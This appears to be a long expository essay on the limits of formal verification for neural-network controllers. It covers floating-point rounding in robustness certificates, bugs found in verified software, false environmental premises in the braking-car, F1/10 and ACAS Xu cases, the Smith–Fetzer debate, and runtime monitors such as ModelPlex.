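The best evidence on networks that nobody has sabotaged comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculated with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On three normally trained image networks, false certificates existed only for changes to the image of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the sizes people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, an automated search around every certified test image found none.

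Murray got a different result after giving the networks large internal values that cancel out in exact arithmetic. On a chip, the cancellation leaves rounding errors, which here were about a million times larger than before. The modified digit network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

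Rounding is very unlikely to matter for an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, but the certificate provides no evidence that a network is ordinary. In exact arithmetic, the sabotaged networks were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

### Whether a proof can enclose every rounding error

In a public debate in 2024, supporters of provably safe AI defended a general answer to these problems. They argued that a proof only has to establish a range that contains every output a chip could produce, and show that nothing in that range is unsafe. Floating-point standards fix how each operation rounds, so anyone can calculate the largest error it can introduce. On this view, an unpredictable order of addition widens the range but doesn't prevent a proof.

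Suppose the car brakes whenever the braking network's output is above 0, and a verifier has proved that the exact output is at least 0.01 at every gap of 45 m or less. Suppose also that rounding can shift the output by at most 0.0001, whatever order the chip adds in. Then the output on the chip is at least 0.0099 at those gaps, so we can conclude that the car brakes without knowing the order.

Critics replied that for large networks the range would become too wide to be useful. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but basic interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values, and gives a range from −1 to 1. A network contains a vast number of quantities that depend on each other in this way, and the excess width can grow from layer to layer. For a language model with 405 billion parameters and 8-bit numbers, one critic expected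 the range to exclude nothing, and another offered to bet against proofs of nontrivial bounds.

The supporters pointed out that verifiers can track such dependencies and split the inputs into smaller ranges. The critics answered that tracking every dependency takes exponential time. Their evidence was indirect. They had seen ranges grow very wide even in tiny models, but they acknowledged that imprecise weights, not rounding, had caused this.

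Murray's certifier provides direct measurements for networks of moderate size. It starts from the margin m, which is the amount by which the network's chosen answer beats a rival answer on the chip. The exact margin changes by at most L for each unit of change in the image, and the permitted change is ε. The certifier approves an image if, for every rival answer,

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error for the original image, and E₂ bounds it for any permitted variation of that image. Both are needed because L applies only to exact arithmetic, so the argument has to go from the chip's output for the original image to the exact output, then to the exact output for the changed image, and finally to the chip's output for the changed image. The bounds hold for any order of addition within a neuron, which answers the objection that the order is unknown for networks of this type.

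The share of test images with a certificate often fell only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits and from 83.65% to 82.16% for pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, then recovered to 32.95% when Murray replaced some of the worst-case estimates with measurements from a more precise run of the network. The drop was larger for CIFAR-10 because its images have much larger total input values relative to the permitted change, which increases the worst-case rounding error. Network size does not explain the drop, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters.

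The number format sets a harder limit. If u is the largest relative error of a single rounding and n is the number of terms in a sum, the method is useful only when n × u is far below 1. The longest sums in the CIFAR-10 network have 3,072 terms, so n × u is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻²⁴, and 1.5 in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹. At 16 bits, the certifier approved no images for any network.

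This supports the critics' doubts about large models that run at low precision, at least for worst-case bounds of this kind. It also suggests that rounding shouldn't prevent proofs about small controllers. The car-following network that passed 1,000 simulated runs had 16 neurons in each layer, and for a sum of 16 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, n × u is about one in a million. The supporters proposed leaving the large model unverified and requiring it to produce a simple controller with a safety proof. The critics thought that AI systems restricted this way could not compete with unrestricted ones.

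One critic also argued that for large models, people will have to assume that rounding errors behave like noise and not as if an enemy had chosen them. The critic considered this assumption reasonable, and Murray's results for normally trained networks are consistent with it. But it is an extra premise, which the sabotaged networks violate.

### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

Murray's method still relies on unverified software and on assumptions about arithmetic. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate, unverified program of about 2,000 lines of Python. The theorem assumes that the chip rounds to the nearest representable number and preserves extremely small values. TensorFlow, another common library, replaces such values with zero in its 32-bit calculations. Murray has extended the theory to that case, but the machine-checked proof does not cover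 it. The method also covers only activation functions that a chip can compute without rounding, such as the ReLU.

ERAN was the only comparable public tool Murray found, and its designers also intended it to be sound for floating-point execution. As distributed, its GPU version certified almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of the five networks in the comparison. Most of the loss came from its allowance for rounding, so the critics' concern about useless bounds applies to some existing tools even for moderately sized networks.

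Another approach is to verify the program's source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes work in which the network is written in a language such as C, which specifies details that ONNX leaves open, and then verified as ordinary software. The proof then applies to code that someone could compile. However, Cordeiro and his co-authors reported in the paper on the implementation gap that software verifiers have difficulty with the size and complexity of neural-network code, and that automated testing was finding more faults.

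*TAO* (2025) addresses the related problem of checking that a computer ran the right network when computers that run it correctly can still disagree in the last few digits. Its protocol accepts results within a tolerance based on theoretical error limits and measured errors, and it traces any dispute to a single operation. This could help establish that the running network is the one in the theorem. But because the tolerance depends partly on measurements, acceptance is strong evidence but not proof, and the protocol doesn't check whether the network is safe.

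Avoiding floating-point numbers may be simplest for a small controller. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as no intermediate sum is too large for the format. Jia and Rinard recommended rounding weights and activations to fixed multiples for this reason, and Szász and colleagues also consider fixed-point arithmetic a possible way to achieve practical soundness. The verifier must then reason about integers, which requires different methods from those in α,β-CROWN.

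The alternative is to fix the order of addition and have the verifier follow it exactly. A car manufacturer could do this for a network on a dedicated chip. The guarantee would then apply to that chip with that version of the software. After every update, the manufacturer would have to repeat the proof or show that nothing relevant had changed.

### How verified software has performed

Even with the arithmetic settled, the controller depends on other software. Engineers were proving conventional programs correct long before they began verifying neural networks, and the faults later found in those programs show which parts of the trusted base tend to fail.

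In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, for example to keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk. The operating system did not behave as the proofs assumed, so the theorems were true but did not apply. A few bugs were in the specifications, so a correct proof established less than users expected. Others were in the verification tools, where a fault could make an unproved program look proved.

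CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a proof that the machine code it generates behaves like the source program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found errors in the part of CompCert that first processes the source code, which had no proof, but none in the verified optimisation stages. Their search took about six years of processor time. They also found that CompCert could generate instructions containing a number too large for the space available, because the formal model of the processor left out that limit. The next program in the chain caught the error, and the theorem was still true of the modelled processor.

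The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification, publish a list of the proof's assumptions. These include the correctness of the hardware, the code that starts the machine, some hand-written assembly code and the management of the processor's caches. The first proof, in 2009, also assumed that the C compiler was correct, but later work removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiled program. A defect in anything the proof still assumes is correct could make the system fail without contradicting the proof.

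The blog post is about a more recent case, lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean in 2026. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By June, Lean was presenting a version that replaced the fixed limit with a maximum output size the user chooses.

The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the code would not appear to be verified, and had a Claude agent attack what remained. Sixteen programs fed the code altered and malformed data for about 19 hours, in more than 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two faults.

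The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculated that total with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23. The program could then write past the end of that space, a kind of error that attackers often use to take control of a computer. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that makes the program report that it is out of memory instead.

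The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code used the file size listed in the archive without checking it, so a tiny archive with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Neither fault contradicted the theorem, which describes what happens to data that lean-zip has compressed itself. The malicious archives were not produced that way. The theorem would also hold for a program that left data unchanged when compressing and decompressing, but lean-zip has other proofs that cover the compression format. Unlike the kernel bugs of that summer, the runtime fault affected how verified programs ran and didn't let anyone prove a false statement.

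These cases may be unrepresentative, since people write about verified programs mainly when something goes wrong. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998. Its engineers developed the safety-critical control software with the B method, which requires a proof for each step from the specification to the code. Almost ten years after the line opened, they reported that they had found no bugs in that software. CompCert's verified stages and lean-zip's verified code also withstood long and determined searches for errors.

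This is a small sample, and much of the evidence comes from people who built the systems or promote the methods, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Verified code has rarely turned out to be wrong, and most of the known faults were in unverified code next to it, in the specification or in the model of the machine. A bettor who has seen the braking proof should therefore spend more time checking the unit conversions, the runtime and the version of the software on the chip than rereading the proof.

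Line 14 also had the advantage that its designers controlled most of the conditions the software depends on, because its trains run on their own track, with doors along the platform edge. A car manufacturer can control the chip and, to some extent, the brakes, but not the weather or the other traffic.

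## Assumptions about the environment

Suppose the braking theorem is true and the chip runs exactly the controller that the verifier analysed. The car can still hit the obstacle if it rains. On a wet road, full braking might slow the car by only 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² that the theorem assumes. The car covers 2 m before the brakes take hold, as it would on a dry road, but it then needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. That makes 52 m in total, and the obstacle is 45 m away. After 43 m of braking,

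v² = 400 − 2 × 4 × 43 = 56,

so the car hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h).

The barrier function h = d − v²/10 shows where the argument fails. It equals 3 m when the car starts braking, and on a dry road it never falls. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², h falls by 0.2 m for every metre travelled and reaches zero after 15 m. The obstacle is then 28 m away, but the car is still moving at 16.7 m/s and needs 35 m to stop.

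The proof and the code contain no mistakes, and the theorem is still true because one of its premises was false. Someone who bet that the car would be safe therefore loses, even though a bet on the theorem wins.

### The premises and how they fail

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) identifies three assumptions behind most safety proofs for vehicles: the vehicle knows where the relevant objects are, the designer has a complete model of what every agent might do, and the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects. The braking theorem makes all three assumptions and a few others, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true.

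| Type of assumption | In the braking theorem | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s² | Worn brakes or a wet road allow only 4 m/s² |
| Disturbances | No outside force reduces that figure | A 10% downhill slope takes away about 1 m/s² |
| Sensing | The network receives the true gap and speed | A sensor that overstates distances by 10% can delay braking until the gap is 40.9 m, when the car needs 42 m |
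| Initial state | The gap is at least 45 m at the start | A box lands on the road 30 m ahead, and the car hits it at about 11 m/s |
| Other agents | The obstacle does not move | An obstacle rolling towards the car at 1 m/s covers 4.1 m before the car stops, which uses up the 3 m margin |
| Specification | The only harm is hitting the obstacle | Another car runs into this one from behind |

The boundaries between these types are partly a matter of convenience. For example, an engineer could treat the slope as part of the dynamics, and the proof would be just as good. Including the slope somewhere in the assumptions matters more than which type it is assigned to.

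Specification errors are the hardest to notice, because someone can get hurt even when every other premise holds and the car behaves exactly as proved. Suppose a second car with equally good brakes is following 15 m behind, and its driver reacts one second late. The second car travels 20 m further than it would have with an instant reaction, so it hits the first. This collision does not violate the safety property, which covers only the obstacle ahead.

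In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) describes a programmer who wants a program that factors a number C, and specifies that it should produce two numbers A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then adds the condition that neither answer may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Each version could be proved to meet its specification. Physical objects are even harder to specify adequately. Smith points out that a cold plastic bag could satisfy a specification of a refrigerator's temperature, volume, power consumption and cost, and so could a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door.

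Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, considers errors of this kind the main problem. The blogger egdaylight quotes her as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

### The price of weaker assumptions

The natural response to the wet-road crash is to prove a theorem that covers wet roads. If the car may decelerate at only 4 m/s², the network has to brake at 55 m instead of 45 m to keep the 3 m margin. On ice, where deceleration might be 1 m/s², the car needs 202 m to stop. To keep the 45 m threshold on ice, an engineer has to lower the speed limit to about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

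A weaker premise means a larger disturbance set W. Enlarging W never makes the actual conditions more likely to fall outside it, but the theorem has to hold for everything in W, so each addition could make it false. For example, the network that brakes at 45 m is provably safe if the car decelerates at 5 m/s², but provably unsafe at 4 m/s². If W includes brakes that do nothing, no controller can be proved safe. Even when the theorem for a larger W is true, it is harder to prove because the verifier's boxes grow faster.

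Suppose a fleet's records show deceleration below 5 m/s² on one trip in 10,000, below 4 on one in 100,000 and below 1 on one in 10 million. Lowering the assumed minimum from 5 to 4 makes this premise ten times less likely to fail and adds 10 m to the stopping distance. Lowering it from 4 to 1 reduces the risk by another factor of 100 but adds 150 m, and a car that brakes for everything within 200 m is not much use in a city. Somebody has to choose which minimum to assume, and no theorem determines the right one.

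The number also has to get into the controller. Fulton and colleagues describe a car at position x approaching a stop sign at position m. It may always brake, with deceleration b, but it may accelerate, at up to A, only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

where ε is the longest time between decisions. The last term allows for the speed and distance the car gains if it accelerates until the next decision. The theorem that such a car never passes the sign holds for every positive b, but the software needs a particular value. At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 s, the rule permits acceleration up to 42.8 m from the sign if b is 5, and only up to 53.0 m if b is 4. If someone enters 5 and the road allows 4, the car can accelerate when it is already about 10 m too close to stop.

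### A verified racing car

An experiment in *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) shows how a false premise about sensing can affect real hardware. The researchers trained neural networks to steer a small racing car, the F1/10, around right-angled bends in a hallway. The car measured its distance from the walls by LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and detects their reflections. Most of the networks received 21 of the 1,081 rays its scanner could produce. The car drove at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

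The team used a verifier called Verisig to prove that the car never came within 0.3 m of a wall. The proof covered seven seconds, long enough to take one bend, from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide. Verisig succeeded with seven of the twelve networks that used 21 rays, ran out of time on four and crashed on the last.

The researchers then drove the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with each network. They first covered most of the reflective surfaces, and then repeated the runs with the surfaces exposed. A run was safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

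| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two of the verified networks did far worse than the rest. Each was safe in nine runs out of ten with the shiny surfaces covered, but with them exposed, one was safe in two runs and the other in none. The model assumed that each ray returned the true distance to the wall, but a ray that hit a shiny surface could bounce away, and the scanner then reported open space. When the researchers deleted five rays near the bend in simulation, the network that had crashed every time was safe in 24% of runs, while two sturdier networks were safe in 75% and 83%.

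Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. Their figures don't really support this, because the unverified networks did almost equally well in those conditions (90% safe, against 91%). The difficulty of the proof may have been more informative than its success. The team had to cut the starting strip into 0.2 cm slices to verify the two networks that later failed, whereas 0.5 cm slices were enough for the other five. Needing finer slices suggests that small changes in the input have large effects. This is only weak evidence, because each network had ten runs and only two performed poorly.

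Verifiers have improved since 2019, so the limit of about 40 rays the team found is out of date, but the problem with reflections doesn't depend on the verifier. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 follow-up, used data from the same type of car and included the reflected rays in its model by treating them as adversarial noise.

### Proved networks in unsafe aircraft

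The racing car's proof covered the whole closed loop but had a false premise. Proofs about ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, often have a different weakness, which is that they cover only the neural network. Researchers compressed the large table of the system's original rules by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks, which became a standard benchmark for verifiers. One benchmark property is that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this doesn't establish that the turn comes in time, or that the advice one second later is sensible.

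Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the aircraft never collide. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed all advice exactly and at once, and that the other aircraft (the intruder) flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally with no vertical separation.

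Their method works backwards from collisions. It divides all possible collisions into small groups, 1,267,200 in the first attempt, and calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then checks whether the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that there are finitely many inputs to try. It repeats this, second by second, until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, the rounded system has a complete path to a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter from its starting point without rounding, to check that the original networks also failed.

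The search usually found a genuine collision in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back and caused the collision. People often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of collisions, and a system can pass that test while causing new collisions.

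They could prove safety only under narrower conditions. The rounded system was safe if the aircraft flew at between 305 and 366 m/s, and the proof took about 32 minutes. At 294 m/s, just below that range, they found another collision when using the original networks.

These findings are compatible with every correct proof about the individual networks. They concern an early prototype, so they are not evidence that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. But they are a good reason to ask, whenever someone calls a network verified, whether the verified property is about the network's output or about collisions.

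### Recent work on perception and simulation

Researchers have since extended proofs to controllers that use images instead of receiving the vehicle's position and speed directly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a sound method for verifying them. The verifier still needs the position and speed, along with a model of the dynamics and scenes that it can break into separate objects. All of this is available in a simulator. On a real road, according to the paper, the method would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. Like other worst-case methods, it can also reject behaviour that is nearly always safe.

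Other researchers try to measure that difference and keep a safety margin larger than it. In the braking theorem, the model car stops at least 3 m from the obstacle. If the real car's position never differs from the model's by more than 2 m, the real car stops at least 1 m short. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply a statistical version of this idea to the F1/10 car and an underwater vehicle. They estimate from simulated runs how close the vehicle comes to violating its specification, and add an allowance for the difference between the simulated and real trajectories. When the real system doesn't fit the model's equations, they have to estimate the allowance from runs of the real system, so the allowance holds with high confidence, not certainty.

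Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They use finitely many data points but prove that the bound holds for every state, including unsampled ones. Engineers can then use the simple model to design a controller that allows for the error. The guarantee covers only the simulator, which the researchers calibrate with real-world data. It would apply to the real world only if the simulator were accurate, which is again an assumption. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends this work to systems with random behaviour.

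The most recent approach alternates training and checking. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) gradually enlarge the region of conditions in which a controller works, testing the controller statistically in simulation as they go. This produces a controller and a region in which it has passed the tests. They report that the size of this region is a useful indicator of the controller's quality before deployment. Such a result is weaker than a theorem about every state, but it is harder to mistake for certainty because it involves two probabilities, for example 99% confidence that the controller fails in fewer than one run in 1,000.

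All of these methods replace an unexamined assumption with a smaller or better-tested one. That can justify a much higher credence in safety, but some assumption about the world always remains.

### Whether any proof can reach the world

Smith argued in 1985 that this is unavoidable. He began his talk at a conference on accidental nuclear war with an incident from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

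Smith thought that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Engineers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world, and the proof shows only that the two agree. If the designers forget the moon, it is missing from both, and the proof still succeeds. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He argued that logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but nobody has one of how a model relates to the world. Simulation doesn't help, since a simulator is also a model. Andrew Dickson has since raised a similar objection to formal verification as a route to AI safety.

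Smith thought proofs had value because writing one forces people to spell out their model, and they often discover mistakes on the way. He also accepted that some domains, such as the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, are regular enough to model fairly well. His argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't determine how much confidence a particular model deserves.

The philosopher James Fetzer drew the more drastic conclusion in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and people can find out what physical causes do only by experience.

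Ten computer scientists responded with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989). They protested that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that Fetzer's reasoning would discredit most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that prominent figures such as Tony Hoare had promised such a guarantee. He also denied having called verification useless, arguing that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

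Hoare wrote that deductive reasoning could in principle reveal "all the consequences of executing [a program] in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted the sentence without its last four words, and a reader, Richard Dudley, objected that the missing words mattered. Barwise replied that "environment" was ambiguous. The consequences do follow by deduction if it means a mathematical description of the surroundings, but Fetzer's argument applies if it means an actual machine in an actual place.

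Several critics thought Fetzer's argument proved too much. Bill Bevier and two colleagues observed that it would count equally against using mathematics anywhere in physical science. Barwise agreed that a theorem about a computer is no more doubtful than a theorem about anything else, provided the evidence for the model is equally good. In *Fetzer*, an email to a discussion list, Ladkin (2019) uses a trick to reject the claim that it is impossible to prove that a real program satisfies its specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every real program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the literal claim, but only with a specification that excludes nothing.

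Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The people who maintain the verified kernel seL4 still test the parts that the proof assumes are correct, the timing, and whether the interface does what its users intended. Paulson thinks every assumption has to be dealt with somehow, though not necessarily by proof.

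Despite the tone of their dispute, Fetzer and his critics all accepted that a theorem about a model can't by itself make anyone certain about a machine. They disagreed about how much this matters, and the answer depends on the model. Engineers design chips to behave like their mathematical descriptions, and they have a great deal of evidence that the chips do. Barwise thought it much harder to model a computer's surroundings, especially its users, and called modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. For the braking car, the same reasoning suggests that we should be much less certain about the road than about the processor.

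### When someone chooses the conditions

Evidence about the road usually comes from experience. If deceleration fell below 5 m/s² on one of the last 10,000 trips, it seems reasonable to put the probability for the next trip at about one in 10,000. This assumes the next trip is like a random draw from the earlier ones. Changes to the car or its surroundings can undermine that assumption, which is why Fulton and colleagues warn that a purely statistical case for safety has to start again after even a slight modification. Someone who wants the car to crash can undermine it completely, even if wet roads are rare, by placing the obstacle where the road is already wet or pouring oil on a dry one.

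The ACAS Xu study gives an idea of the size of the effect. For comparison with their directed search, Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters in which the vertical distance between the aircraft was shrinking. These produced about one collision per 21 million encounters. In every collision, the protected aircraft flew at 105 m/s or less, whereas the directed search had found a collision at 294 m/s. A million random encounters without a collision would therefore have been good evidence about random encounters, but almost no evidence about an intruder whose pilot had run the search first.

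The racing car was vulnerable to a much cruder attack. One of its verified networks was safe in nine runs out of ten when the shiny surfaces were covered, but in none when they were exposed. Anyone could have made the car unsafe by removing the covers, without touching the car or its software.

Proof has an advantage over testing as long as the attacker stays within the premises. The braking theorem holds for every deceleration of 5 m/s² or more, whether the value arises by chance or an attacker chooses it. Outside the premises, the theorem provides no protection. Engineers can extend W to include the attacks they foresee, as the 2023 work on LiDAR did with reflected rays, but this makes the theorem harder to prove or the car more cautious. A runtime monitor, which checks the premises during operation, may detect some of the attacks they did not foresee.

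For attacks that remain possible, a bettor has to ask who could create the necessary conditions, what it would cost them and what they would gain. A clean record may only mean that nobody has had a reason to try, and a large bet can provide one. At odds of a million to one, someone who bets a dollar on a crash stands to win a million dollars, far more than the price of the oil needed to cause it.

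## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks a proof's assumptions while the system runs and hands control to a fallback, such as emergency braking, when observations contradict them. A manufacturer can't keep oil off the road, but a car can measure how quickly it slows down. If the measurements show that the road is slippery while the car still has room to stop, the proof's false assumption about grip does no harm.

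The monitor has to check whether the system still behaves like the model, because an alarm based on the safety property itself would go off too late, when the car hit the obstacle. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) show in *ModelPlex* how to derive such a check from the verified model. They write that "all bets are off" if the real system doesn't fit the model, but that the verified properties hold if it does.

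### Deriving a monitor from a verified model

The main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank has level x and maximum level m, and a controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The controller may drain the tank at a rate of up to 1, or fill it at up to (m − x)/ε, which would bring the level exactly to the maximum after ε seconds. A short proof shows that the model tank never overflows.

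ModelPlex starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous observed state to the new one. This is the right thing to check, but it involves differential equations and is too slow to evaluate during operation. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore tries to prove it in advance. The attempt fails, because the statement is false for many pairs of states, but it reduces the statement to simple arithmetic. Whatever remains unproved becomes the monitor. If x⁺ is the new level and t the time since the last decision, the monitor for the tank checks that

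−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

At each control cycle, the monitor inserts the measured values. It calculates with intervals, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't hide a mismatch.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the latest state is safe if the model is safe, the system started in a permitted state, and every pair of successive states has passed the test. Because the tests check this particular run, the theorem does not need to assume that the model is accurate in general.

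The same idea works for the braking car. Suppose the brakes are on, and the car has speed v and gap d at one check and v⁺ and d⁺ at the next, t seconds later. If it is still moving and has slowed by at least 5 m/s² throughout, then

v⁺ ≤ v − 5t and d⁺ ≥ d − vt + 2.5t².

Inserting both into the barrier function h = d − v²/10 gives

h⁺ ≥ d − vt + 2.5t² − (v − 5t)²/10 = d − v²/10 = h.

So h cannot have fallen between two checks that the car passes, and the 3 m margin from the original proof is intact.

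This test is a model monitor, which compares the whole system with the model after the fact. ModelPlex also produces controller monitors, which check actions before they reach the valves or brakes and replace any that the verified controller would not have allowed. The fallback that overrode the car-following networks of Prebet and colleagues followed this principle. A prediction monitor calculates whether the system could become unsafe before the next check if the physics differed from the model by up to a given amount.

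In a simulation of the tank with a check every two seconds, the controller chose an excessive inflow after four seconds. The controller monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, water entered 0.05 units per second faster than the controller had ordered. The controller monitor could not detect this because the order was acceptable, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough that the fallback prevented an overflow.

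Mitsch and Platzer also derived controller monitors for models of cruise control, speed limits, train control and a ground robot, but they derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank. They left open how to translate a monitor's formula into machine code without introducing errors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *VeriPhy*, a system that uses three provers to connect the verified model to an executable program. They tested the result on commodity robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, and verified monitors check this during operation.

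### Alarms that come too late

Suppose the braking car has a perfect monitor that checks it every 0.1 s, and the road is wet. The network triggers full braking at 45 m, and the brakes take hold at 43 m. At the next check, the car should have slowed from 20 m/s to 19.5 m/s or less, but it is travelling at 19.6 m/s, so the monitor raises the alarm at once.

The obstacle is 41 m away, and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 48 m to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s, just as it would have without a monitor. The monitor works correctly, but the first evidence that the premise is false arrives too late to prevent the collision.

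A prediction monitor could intervene earlier if its designers allowed for a deceleration of only 4 m/s². But to protect the car on a road that stays wet, it would have to start braking at least 52 m from the obstacle. That is as early as the car would have to brake if the theorem had assumed 4 m/s² from the start, and the monitor would still fail on ice. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far the real system may differ from the model. In that case, the fallback is only a best effort.

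A less demanding solution is for the car to look for evidence sooner, by braking briefly at 60 m. On a wet road, it would measure the weak deceleration, keep braking and stop about 8 m short of the obstacle. On a dry road, it would release the brakes and continue to 45 m. However, the test covers only the few metres of road on which the car brakes, so it would miss oil that someone had poured 40 m from the obstacle.

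ModelPlex takes the fallback from the controller in the verified model, so the proof that the fallback is safe assumes the same description of the brakes and the road that the alarm gives reason to doubt. Full braking can also cause a rear-end collision.

### What to do once the model has failed

A verified fallback is a sensible default, but if the model is wrong, the actions it classifies as safe may be unsafe. For this reason, Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* proposes Justified Speculative Control (JSC), a method for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. As long as the observations fit the model, the controller may choose only verified actions. When they stop fitting, it may choose any action, including ones the model classifies as unsafe.

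For a car that can't stop in time on a wet road, this could mean steering onto the verge, even if the proof never considered steering. The freedom may help, but it comes with no guarantee and makes false alarms more dangerous. After a false alarm, a system using ModelPlex falls back to a cautious action, whereas one using JSC is no longer restricted to verified actions.

Under the safety theorem for JSC, every state the controller reaches while learning is safe if four conditions hold. The model must have a valid safety proof, the monitors must come from that model, and learning must begin in a permitted state. The environment must also respond as the model describes to every action the verified controller allows, in every state. The theorem therefore covers the restricted phase but not the free choices that follow a real mismatch. Fulton and Platzer also assume that the controller observes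 the complete state directly.

They tested JSC on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controller from 12,848 starting states.

| Result from each starting state | JSC | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

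JSC had no crashes, which is consistent with the theorem. The paper also claims that JSC fell behind less often, but according to these figures it fell behind more often. The JSC controller lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states, so it was safe but not very useful. The ordinary controller still crashed from 82% of them, so it is a weak baseline.

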